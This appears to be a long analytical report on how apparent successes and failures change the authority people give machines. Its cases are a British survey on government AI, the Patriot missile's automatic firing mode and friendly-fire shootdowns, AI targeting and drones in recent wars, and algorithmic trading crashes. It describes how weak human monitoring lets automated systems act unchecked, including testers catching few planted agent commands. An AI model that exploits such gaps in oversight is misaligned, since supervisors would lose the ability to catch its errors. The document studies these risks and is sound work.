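Success can also do harm that questions about trust don't measure. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe a process they call "failure by success". Early gains encourage a government to use more AI, until citizens realise that they can't understand or challenge its decisions and that the state can no longer manage without it.

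A preregistered survey experiment with 1,198 people in Britain tested parts of this. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare and bail. In some versions officials did the work, and in others AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. Some of the AI versions also included a paragraph about one of the risks.

Reading about the benefits of the state's use of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised the sense of having lost control from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale. When participants also read about a risk, the sense of lost control reached about 5.4, and trust fell below its level in the version with human officials. Between 66% and 71% of participants in this case wanted the state to use less AI.

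The share of people who wanted more AI fell from 45.4% to 23% after they read only about its benefits. Wuttke and colleagues think this happened because the AI in the description had largely met the demand, not because of a backlash. Someone who wants some automation, and has just read that the tax office has it, can reasonably answer that the current level is right. If real voters behaved this way, a success would reduce demand for the next expansion, as in a pull-forward.

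The experiment doesn't test the sequence that "failure by success" requires, because no participant lived with a beneficial system for a year and then discovered its drawbacks. The paragraphs about risk also stated the problems outright, whereas a real government would probably dispute them.

### How delegation grows anyway

Even if failures weigh more than successes, people keep giving machines more authority, partly because a working machine succeeds far more often than it fails. At the ratio in the memory test, where one failure offsets three successes, an aid that is right 90% of the time gains 90 units of trust per hundred trials and loses 30.

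People also don't see every failure. Suppose each apparent success raises trust by 1 unit and each noticed failure lowers it by 3, and an agent gets 60 of 100 tasks right. If its user notices all 40 failures, trust falls by 60 units (60 − 3 × 40). If the user notices only 20 and takes the other 20 for successes, trust rises by 20 (80 − 3 × 20). Trust falls only when the user notices more than 25 failures in the 100 tasks, however many there really are.

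Users probably miss many failures. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, users tended to expect the kinds of failure they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. That study measured expectations, but in Anthropic's approval experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted commands. At that rate, a user would notice fewer than 14 failures per hundred tasks even if the agent failed at all of them, and trust would keep rising. This calculation shouldn't be taken literally, because it combines a ratio from a picture test with a detection rate for computer commands, but it shows that poor detection can easily outweigh a threefold penalty for failure.

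People also forget failures they notice. When asked to recall an agent failing them, only 36 of the 73 users described a specific case. Sixteen people later read about agents flattering their users or apologising excessively. Thirteen of them said they had experienced this, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an average person's trust levelled off after repeated use of the same machine. If people didn't see the machine's failures, their trust would level off higher than its reliability justifies. That could explain a one-time rise in the authority people hand to machines, but a lasting acceleration would need something more, such as a steady supply of better machines or new users.

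### From one participant to an organisation

In most of these experiments, the person who watches the machine also decides whether to use it, and decides again every minute or so. A participant who loses faith in the AI can take over in the next round without penalty. In a firm, a clerk may see the errors while a manager sets the permissions, and those permissions stay in force until someone changes them. If the firm has already moved the clerk to other work, withdrawing the permission is expensive. Laboratory results therefore probably exaggerate how readily people withdraw authority from a machine after it fails.

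These experiments may also exaggerate how readily reliance on a machine rises. A participant who likes an agent can use it more immediately, but a manager may first need the agreement of lawyers, insurers and the people who will take the blame. Participants in the memory test could earn a bonus of between $1 and $5, whereas a manager might lose their job by delegating too early or lose customers by delegating too late.

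The experiments provide the least evidence about how people respond to successes they only see or hear about. Nearly all the participants judged a machine from their own dealings with it. The British survey comes closest to testing second-hand news of a success, but its descriptions were hypothetical. The sessions are also too short to show whether a success leads people to hand over more authority in the long run or only to hand it over sooner. In an organisation, that difference may take years to appear.

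## Wartime demonstrations: the Patriot missile, drones and AI targeting

The US Army has used the Patriot air-defence missile for more than thirty years, long enough to show how one organisation responded to a machine's apparent success and later to its fatal mistakes. Much of the evidence comes from John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to trust the system to decide when to fire, and how the system lost that authority in 2003.

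### Two ways to fire

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies an object, and an operator must authorise the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it. These are clear examples of approve-first and act-unless-stopped control, although operators can also abort a missile in flight.

Patriot's engineers adapted the firing logic for its automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft don't fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot works in lower airspace, where friendly aircraft are common and tracks are often ambiguous. In early studies, Hawley found the logic too "brittle" for ordinary air defence, meaning that it couldn't reliably handle unusual situations. Some people in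 the Army still wanted automatic mode to be the default, but when the first units received Patriot in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use that mode.

### From the Scuds to the Tornado

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. In January 1991 Iraq began firing modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because an interception was too fast and complicated for a person to direct. Television carried the night-time launches around the world. Crews reported some close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot didn't shoot any down.

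In Hawley's account, the Army came home very pleased with Patriot, became complacent and kept using automatic mode. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, but it had no effect. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, links the "seeming success" of 1991 to a culture of reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question".

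This transferred real authority to the machine. The crews could still stop a launch, but they had become less able to tell when they should. Patriot was supposed to operate under "positive human control", a requirement similar to the one in the Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons. Nobody had clearly defined positive human control, and Hawley found that people considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console.

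During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. About a week later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

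Two in 11 is 18% of engagements, but the risk to any one aircraft flying past a battery was far lower. In 1991, Patriot had engaged about 44 Scuds without shooting down a friendly aircraft. By the formula for failure-free runs, that record was still compatible with a friendly-fire rate of up to 6.6% per engagement, even if nothing had changed by 2003.

### Launchers on standby

After the first shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but ordered their launchers onto standby. The computer could still order a shot, but no missile would leave until somebody brought a launcher back to ready, so the order to do that became, in effect, the approval to fire.

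In the second incident, radar interference created a false track, and Patriot classified it as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. That order ordinarily meant to prepare for a shot, and the director intended only that. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

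Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, which Hawley considers unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The safeguard was badly designed because it left the machine's permission to fire in place and blocked firing with a setting that people might change for another reason.

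The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then withdrew much more authority by barring them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the rule took Patriot out of combat. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

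Patriot lost authority despite nine successful interceptions in the same campaign. The risk to its own pilots probably made the Air Force quicker to act than a manager who never sees the errors a clerk deals with. An organisation may take authority back quickly if the people at risk from a machine also control its permissions.

Engineers later improved human review of Patriot's decisions by adding a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as a step back from full automation. The setting formally restored the requirement for approval before firing, but the Army did not substantially lengthen training. In later tests, operators still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

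### How many Scuds did Patriot hit?

The success that impressed the Army was probably much smaller than it looked. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Norman Schwarzkopf once put Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President Bush put it at 41 out of 42. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reports that the official success rate fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May and 59% in April 1992. The last figure combines about 70% in Saudi Arabia, where Patriot engaged some 28 Scuds, with about 40% in Israel, where it engaged some 16.

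Even the 59% figure rested on poor data. Most Patriot units ran without recording devices, apparently because the Army feared the devices would cause malfunctions. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer investigated about a third of the engagements days or weeks later, often after people had filled in the craters. The Army then treated a lack of ground damage as evidence that Patriot had succeeded.

The operators' screens could also mislead them. A symbol that looked like a hit appeared when an interceptor's signal cut off at the expected moment of detonation, even if the interceptor had clearly missed the Scud.

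The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reviewed the engagements that the Army was most confident about. Its *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed Scud in four engagements, about 9% of the total. Another 16% had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot came close.

Theodore Postol and George Lewis, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to settle the question with television footage. The video ran at 30 frames a second. A Scud at high altitude moved about 70 metres between frames, so they could use that distance as a scale for measuring others in the footage.

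They measured how far the Scud was from the Patriot's explosion in the first frame that showed the explosion. They scored a clear miss if that distance was at least as far as the Scud travelled in three frames. The Scud could have moved by at most one frame's worth since the explosion, so the Patriot must have missed by at least two frames' worth, or about 140 metres. A Patriot had to explode within 5 to 10 metres of a Scud to destroy it.

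Postol concluded that Patriot hadn't destroyed any Scud warheads. GAO (1992) reported that experts considered the videos unreliable for counting hits because they lacked depth and had poor picture quality. Sullivan and colleagues later examined the technical objections in detail and found most of them weak. The lack of depth matters less for identifying large misses, since an explosion that looks far from the Scud on screen cannot have been close to it in space.

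Israeli evidence also suggests a low interception rate. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said Patriot intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The evidence favours the sceptics, although nobody has the data to establish an exact rate.

The Army formed its opinion of Patriot while the official success rate was close to perfect. That rate fell by more than a third in about a year, but Hawley describes no matching loss of trust before 2003. This suggests that an apparent success can raise trust in a machine before anyone has verified the success, and that a later correction may do little to lower that trust.

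The war also included a very visible failure, when a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a timing calculation that became less accurate the longer the computer ran. After running for more than 100 hours, the battery was searching the wrong part of the sky for the Scud. The failure was a reason to correct the software, but it gave crews little warning that the system might fire at a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

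### Did success cause the change?

The table shows who had to act before a Patriot fired, and the event that most directly preceded each change.

| Period | Needed before firing at a ballistic missile | Preceding event |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 1990 | An operator's approval | None |
| 1991 war | No approval, but operators could stop it | Iraq's Scud attacks |
| 1991 to 2003 | The same, with less experienced crews | Reported success against Scuds |
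| After the Tornado | An order to bring a launcher to ready | First shootdown |
| After the F/A-18 | Permission from the Air Force | Second shootdown |

Crews first gave Patriot this authority before it had succeeded, when they switched to automatic mode to fight the first Scud. Necessity explains that decision well. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) write that Patriot's performance "dramatically demonstrated" the usefulness of automation, but they also argue that faster threats make it necessary. Hawley still supports automatic firing against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, where operators who insist on approving each shot could be overwhelmed.

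Faster missiles are a poor explanation for why crews received less training and were discouraged from questioning the computer between the wars, because a crew with only a minute to notice a mistake needs more skill. The Patriot's apparent success probably contributed to these changes.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. The Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, fixed the requirements early and left testing by operators until late, when major changes were difficult. Patriot had already had trouble distinguishing friends from enemies in training exercises, and a Defense Science Board task force was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the problem.

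Ding also counts a third incident in 2003, in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. In the Tornado case, a British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. Ding doubts that a more experienced crew would have done much better, because it would have had little time or information with which to overrule the computer.

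This convincingly explains why Patriot misidentified aircraft, but not why the Army allowed a system with known identification problems to fire without approval. The two accounts also overlap, since Hawley criticises the same method of buying software and Ding draws on Hawley's testimony.

The claim about 1991 depends heavily on one witness, who had warned the Army and turned out to be right. The 1992 paper shows the warning wasn't hindsight, but it cannot show what would have happened if Patriot had performed badly against the Scuds. Much better evidence would be records of how long batteries spent in automatic mode before and after the war, and the reasons commanders gave for cutting training.

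Hawley's 2007 report also describes control moving from operators to the computer "by degrees" over 25 years, rather than in a sudden jump, as threats became more sophisticated. Most plausibly, Patriot went into automatic mode because of the Scuds, and its apparent success helped keep it there with weaker supervision.

### The demonstration point

Armies also watch other forces' machines. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term "demonstration point" for the moment when a military innovation shows its full value in public. Until then, other states have to guess whether it works. Afterwards they can copy it, look for a defence against it or seek an ally that has it. The bombing of Hiroshima was the demonstration point for nuclear weapons.

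Most governments that learned of Hiroshima never built a bomb. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that adopting an innovation takes money and the organisational capacity to change how a military recruits, trains and operates. *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) describes a similar demonstration effect, in which new practices spread as other states see an innovator use them, but it also attributes some of the spread to cross-border social networks.

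The theory concerns the adoption of weapons and methods, and a military can adopt a weapon without letting it decide anything new.

The US Air Force test-fired a missile from a Predator surveillance drone in February 2001, and the United States used armed Predators in Afghanistan that October. It bought many more over the following years. But people on the ground flew the aircraft, chose the targets and fired the weapons, so arming the Predator gave the machine no authority over the use of those weapons. The decision to arm it also came before the wartime success.

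The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh is a better candidate for a demonstration point. Azerbaijan used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones against Armenian forces and published videos of the strikes. Poland ordered 24 of the drones in May 2021, and several other countries bought them. The videos had the same weakness as a company's product demonstration, because Azerbaijan could leave out the misses.

Armed drones were already spreading before the war, although these purchases look like a response to it. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann emphasise China's role as a supplier in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020). In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), they studied the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and found that security threats and a country's type of government both influenced it.

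The purchase data end the year before the war. They could supply the pre-war trend for an interrupted time series, but an analyst would need data on later purchases to see whether the war changed that trend. Even a clear jump in purchases would not show that humans had handed more authority to machines, because a TB2's operator still authorises its strikes.

Machine authority increased after AlphaDogfight, a simulated air combat contest held in August 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, an advantage that a real fighter would lack.

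In December 2022, AI programs that had previously controlled only a simulated aircraft flew the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2023, they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The programs operated under an act-unless-stopped arrangement, in which safety pilots on board could take control, and they had no authority to fire live weapons.

DARPA already planned to move from simulations to aircraft, so the 5–0 win probably wasn't the main reason for the move. It had started its AI air combat programme in 2019 and used the contest to prepare for later work, including flights. The win may have made the programme easier to defend or fund.

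### Success and jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, humans can hand authority to a drone because it works well or because the enemy has cut its link to the pilot. The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches video from its camera and steers by radio. The signal weakens as the drone descends behind trees or buildings, and jamming can block it completely. With AI terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if the link fails.

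Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in early 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven drones for each hit without the guidance and fewer than two with it. Units that use the drones can see this improvement themselves.

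But much of the improvement comes from avoiding lost links, so the comparison doesn't show that software steers four or five times better than a pilot with a clear signal. Suppose software hits 70% of targets with or without jamming, while a pilot hits 75% with a clear signal and 15% when the enemy jams it. A commander who knows these rates should use the pilot in sectors without jamming and the software in jammed ones. If jamming spreads, commanders will delegate more to the software even though their opinion of it hasn't changed.

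The popularity of fibre-optic drones suggests that jamming is a large part of why commanders have turned to machine control. These drones unwind a thin cable as they fly, which keeps the pilot in control and makes radio jamming useless. Russia and Ukraine both began using them widely in 2024 and 2025. The cables add weight and can snag or break, so commanders who preferred machine control for its own sake would have had little reason to use them.

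Researchers could separate the effect of news about successful strikes from the effect of jamming by comparing units that heard the same news but faced different amounts of jamming. If the news increases delegation, units with good radio links should also start using terminal guidance. If only the jammed units adopt it, necessity is the better explanation. Both causes could also work together, since a commander may need to hear that the software works before using it against jamming.

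Terminal guidance transfers a narrow set of decisions to the drone. A person still chooses the target, but once the link is lost, the drone acts unsupervised for the last seconds, and nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car drives up beside the target. Counting how many targets people select would miss this change.

Other countries have been watching recent wars. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz argues that these wars have "brutally demonstrated" a change in warfare. He says cheap manufacturing, AI and accurate guidance let many countries use large numbers of precise weapons, which he calls "precise mass".

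A more specific example is Merops, an AI-powered system that sends interceptor drones against attack drones. NATO forces used it in a live-fire demonstration in Poland in November 2025, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). An opinion column in The Washington Times (2026) reports that Merops had already produced impressive results in Ukraine, and that American allies in the Middle East then received it for use against Iranian drones.

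This case is closer to a demonstration effect than most of the others because the same system moved from one war to another against a similar threat. It is still evidence of deployment rather than of greater machine authority, since an ally could use the system and require human approval for every interception.

### Maven, Minab and a new command

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, brought attention to AI that helps people choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

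The total of a thousand targets a day doesn't show how much authority Maven had. That rate is one target every 86 seconds, so one person reviewing all of them could barely look at each. But a hundred people working around the clock could spend a combined 2.4 hours on every target, and planners may have approved many of the targets before the war.

A strike in the same war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

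Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

Outdated intelligence and excessive reliance on AI could both have contributed. If an old record listed the school as a military building, software could process the record correctly and still recommend the wrong target. A careful reviewer might have caught the mistake by checking a recent image. A person made the final decision and so had formal authority, but that doesn't show whether they had the time or information to use it.

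On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon would choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operations by 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

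The new authorities discussed in the memo belong to the command and concern matters such as buying equipment. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. None of these authorities permits a drone to choose a target or fire without approval.

The command came after the strikes in Iran, but the timing is weak evidence that Maven's performance led to it. The plan is to combine scattered drone programmes and produce cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers, whereas Maven helps select targets. Hegseth compared the new weapons to the English longbows that helped a smaller army defeat a larger one at Agincourt. The stated purpose is closer to what militaries have learned about cheap drones in Ukraine than to Maven's role.

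The announcement also doesn't guarantee that the military will use many more autonomous weapons. Steckler uses autonomous drones as the main example in identifying eight bottlenecks between the Pentagon's ambitions for AI and its actual use of AI. This fits Horowitz's argument that seeing a successful innovation is only the beginning of adopting it.

Buying more machines after a wartime success could still lead a military to give them more authority years later. If the command buys 10,000 drones and has 500 pilots, it can fly only 500 at a time with one pilot each. Flying all of them at once would require each pilot to supervise 20, with an average of three seconds of attention per minute for each drone. The drones would then have to make more decisions by themselves.

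## Competition on speed: how trading passed to algorithms

Trading passed to machines on a far larger scale than air defence did, although its successes were less visible. A missile interception can be on television the same night, while a trading program's success usually shows up only in the accounts of its owner, who has good reason to keep it private. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes markets in which people on trading floors and desks handled most transactions as recently as the early 2000s. By 2011, common estimates put algorithms' share of trades at nearly half on the main European share exchanges and about three-quarters on the American ones, according to Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review for the British government.

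### What the algorithms decide

Before algorithms, a pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares might have hired a broker to stand on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange and buy a few at a time, to avoid pushing up the price. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) uses this example to explain what an execution algorithm replaced. The fund still decides to buy 30,000 shares, but the algorithm decides when to send each small order, its size and its price.

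A market-making algorithm has more discretion. It continually offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference when other traders accept both offers. It sets both prices and decides when to cancel the offers, without a customer asking for any particular trade.

High-frequency trading depends critically on speed. Aitken, Cumming and Zhan (2014), in *Trade Size, High Frequency Trading, and Co-Location Around the World*, describe firms that move in and out of positions thousands of times a day, hold nothing overnight and make a small profit on each trade. Some of these firms make markets, while others look for out-of-date quotes and trade on them before the traders who posted them can cancel. Traders call this sniping.

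People write these programs, set their limits and can switch them off, but they don't approve individual orders, so the programs act unless someone stops them. CME Group, which runs large American futures exchanges, notes that an algorithm needs no human intervention once it is running, but recommends monitoring it closely. When electronic markets began, the "universal assumption" was that a person would type the orders into a terminal, according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Gerig (2019).

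### Why approval loses the race

When the price of a futures contract on American shares jumps in Chicago, quotes for related assets everywhere become slightly wrong, and the first trader to reach each one makes an almost certain profit. Aquilina and colleagues measured such races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015, including the failed orders that ordinary market data leave out. Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had about one race a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person who took two seconds to read and approve an order would be late by at least 200,000 times that margin.

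The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up roughly a fifth of trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that around $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's share markets. Six firms won 82% of the races.

Two firms that compete for such a prize may both remove human approval even if both would be better off keeping it. Suppose the opportunities are worth £10 million a year. If only one firm requires approval, the other is faster and takes all the money. If they are equally fast, they split it. A firm without approval also runs a 1% chance each year of a £300 million accident, which costs it £3 million a year on average.

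| | Firm B keeps approval | Firm B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps approval | A £5m, B £5m | A £0, B £7m |
| Firm A removes approval | A £7m, B £0 | A £2m, B £2m |

Firm A does better by removing approval whether B keeps it (£7 million against £5 million) or removes it (£2 million against nothing). B faces the same choice, so both remove approval, and each ends up with £2 million instead of the £5 million it would have if both had kept it. There is also about an 18% chance that at least one of them has the accident within ten years.

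Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It holds here as long as accidents cost each firm less than £5 million a year on average, half of the prize. A success changes the outcome only if it lowers a firm's estimate of that cost from above £5 million to below it. Two firms that estimate £6 million would both keep approval. A rival's good year might persuade them that the cost is really £4 million, and then both would remove it. Firms that already estimate £3 million would remove approval without seeing a success. They don't need publicity either, because a slow firm can learn about its rival from its own missed trades.

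The game treats the prize as fixed and leaves out customers, who may gain. Hendershott and colleagues found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies' shares. The game also leaves out changes to the rules of the race. An exchange could collect orders over a short interval and execute them together, so that arriving a microsecond earlier would bring no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the race this way would cut the cost of trading by 17%. The intervals would still be much too short for a person to approve an order, so the change would reduce the reward for speed without restoring human approval.

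### A public win at IBM

Trading had one widely reported contest between people and machines. *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) describes six experiments at IBM, each with equal numbers of people and programs trading in an artificial market. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum, and traders profited by striking deals better than their own limit. The programs made an average profit of 10,381 units, 41% more than the people's 7,358. The IBM team suggested that machine superiority could have an effect "measured in billions of dollars annually".

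News outlets around the world covered the result, but few researchers followed it up. For its review, Foresight searched more than 150 papers that cited it and found only two that reported new contests between people and programs. Two of the review's authors had added two more. One of them, Dave Cliff, had designed one of the winning programs but had never meant it to outperform people.

The review's new experiments weaken the original result somewhat. The IBM design gave traders all their orders at once. When the experimenters released orders gradually, the programs were no longer clearly better, and the review attributes most of their earlier advantage to speed. Speed still matters in a real market, where programs can trade as fast as they are able, but a bank that took the headlines as proof of better judgement would have been mistaken.

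If the contest had prompted firms to adopt algorithms, algorithmic trading should have grown faster after August 2001. Hendershott and colleagues' data start only six months earlier, too late to establish the previous trend, but they show an almost uninterrupted rise from 2001 to 2005. Algorithmic trading had also begun a few years before the contest. The result may have helped to persuade some managers, since IBM's consultants took up the theme in a 2006 report called *The Trader is Dead, Long Live The Trader!*, but the adoption data show no sign of a larger effect.

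### Steady growth and a few jumps

Researchers usually can't see which orders come from algorithms, so Hendershott and colleagues counted electronic messages. For the average large company's shares, the count rose from about 35 messages a minute at the start of 2001 to about 250 by the end of 2005.

One jump in that period clearly came from a change in how the New York exchange published prices. Each share there had a specialist, a dealer whose clerks typed in its best buying and selling prices from opening to close and could barely keep up. If they were slow to publish a change, software usually did it for them after 30 seconds. On 29 January 2003 the exchange began switching to software that published changes immediately, starting with six shares and reaching all of them by 27 May. Message traffic in the most active shares rose by about 50%.

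Because shares switched at different times, those that hadn't yet switched served as a comparison group, which studies of AI successes usually lack. The comparison isn't perfect, since the exchange started with busy shares whose specialists liked new technology, but it is strong evidence that faster feedback from the exchange increased algorithmic trading. The exchange made the change to relieve overworked clerks and free them for a new service, not in response to a recent success by a machine.

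The switch explains only part of the growth. Messages rose about sevenfold in five years, so the 50% jump that came with the switch leaves a nearly fivefold rise unexplained. Message counts also measure how active algorithms are rather than how much authority they have.

*High-Frequency Trading and the Execution Costs of Institutional Investors* (Brogaard, Hendershott and colleagues, 2014) similarly found that high-frequency trading increased after the London Stock Exchange upgraded its systems to respond faster.

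Aitken and colleagues tried to date the arrival of high-frequency trading on exchanges around the world. High-frequency traders use many small orders, so the researchers looked for a fall in average trade size. They dated the start to the first of four consecutive monthly falls, or to the largest single drop. They also recorded when each exchange began to offer co-location, which means renting out space for traders' computers beside its own. The table shows five of the exchanges they studied.

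| Exchange | Estimated start of high-frequency trading | Start of co-location |
|---|---|---|
| New York | May 2003 | April 2008 |
| Toronto | May 2005 | April 2008 |
| Tokyo | May 2005 | January 2010 |
| London | February 2006 | September 2009 |
| National Stock Exchange of India | May 2009 | January 2010 |

High-frequency trading began before co-location on every exchange for which Aitken and colleagues have both dates, by eight months at India's National Stock Exchange and by more than eight years in Switzerland. They conclude that exchanges offered co-location because fast traders were already there and wanted it. Co-location can then draw in other firms. Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide find in *Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders* that brokers who use co-location execute large orders at substantially lower cost.

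The start dates are rough. Nasdaq and Germany's Xetra have start dates of January 2003, but the data begin then, so both could have started earlier. Four monthly falls in trade size in a row are also fairly common. If trade size rose or fell at random each month with equal probability, the first such run would take 30 months to complete on average. Counted from January 2003, that is the middle of 2005, and four exchanges have start dates in April or May of that year.

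Aitken and colleagues have other support for their dates. The dates seemed reasonable given conversations with people at the exchanges, and markets without high-frequency trading mostly showed no large and lasting fall in trade size. But a method that looks for a drop in trade size will produce a single start date even where adoption was gradual, so it can't show whether adoption came in jumps.

Even the start of co-location is hard to date. *Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality*, a study of 42 share markets, treats co-location as an outside event that increased algorithmic trading. A reply with almost the same title, Aitken, Cumming and Zhan's *Algorithmic trading and market quality* (2023), reports that the study's dates differ from those in earlier work by 12.75 months on average and by as much as 46 months. An error of a year can put a real jump in algorithmic trading on the wrong side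 of the event.

The best-supported jumps in algorithmic trading, in New York and London, came after exchanges there introduced faster systems. None of these studies links a jump to a publicised success. Competition and falling costs are enough to explain the steady growth between jumps, although the data can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

### What the failures took back

Portfolio insurance was a formula for protecting a fund in a falling market. A fund using it sold futures on a share index as share prices fell, and sold more the further they fell. One fund can do this without much effect on anyone else, but if many do it at once, each fund's selling lowers the price and prompts the others to sell more. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6%.

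People placed many of the orders that day, so the formula had little formal authority, but they were following it when they sold. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash the formula caused, partly because markets in countries with little portfolio insurance crashed too.

American exchanges responded with circuit breakers, which stop trading for everyone after a large fall. The New York exchange also restricted index arbitrage, a kind of computer-assisted trading that exploits gaps between the prices of futures and the underlying shares. From 1988, once the Dow had moved 50 points in a day, these traders had to send their orders through people on the floor instead of the exchange's electronic system. This rule was the closest the American share market came to taking authority back from machines. It applied only on volatile days, and the exchange later replaced it with looser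 restrictions, which it abolished in 2007.

On 6 May 2010, an investor used an execution algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in 20 minutes. The same investor had earlier spent more than five hours on a sale of that size, with people placing some of the orders.

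The 9% rule tied the algorithm's sales to trading volume, which rises when other programs pass the same contracts back and forth, even if no new buyers have arrived. If volume goes from 50,000 to 150,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm's sales go from 4,500 to 13,500. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that the programs of the most active high-frequency traders kept trading in their usual way as prices fell, which suggests that these traders didn't start the crash. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused futures trading for five seconds.

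Regulators added trading pauses for individual shares and later replaced them with price bands outside which nobody may trade. In 2010 the American share market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), also adopted the market access rule. It requires brokers to have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders and against orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Brokers could no longer let a client's algorithm send orders to an exchange without passing the broker's own checks. But those checks are automatic, and nobody has to approve an order that passes them.

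The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost control of its order router. SEC (2013) traces the accident to incorrectly installed new code, which triggered an old, defective function. That function couldn't recognise when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes the router sent over 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. According to the SEC's order, quoted by Courthouse News, Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

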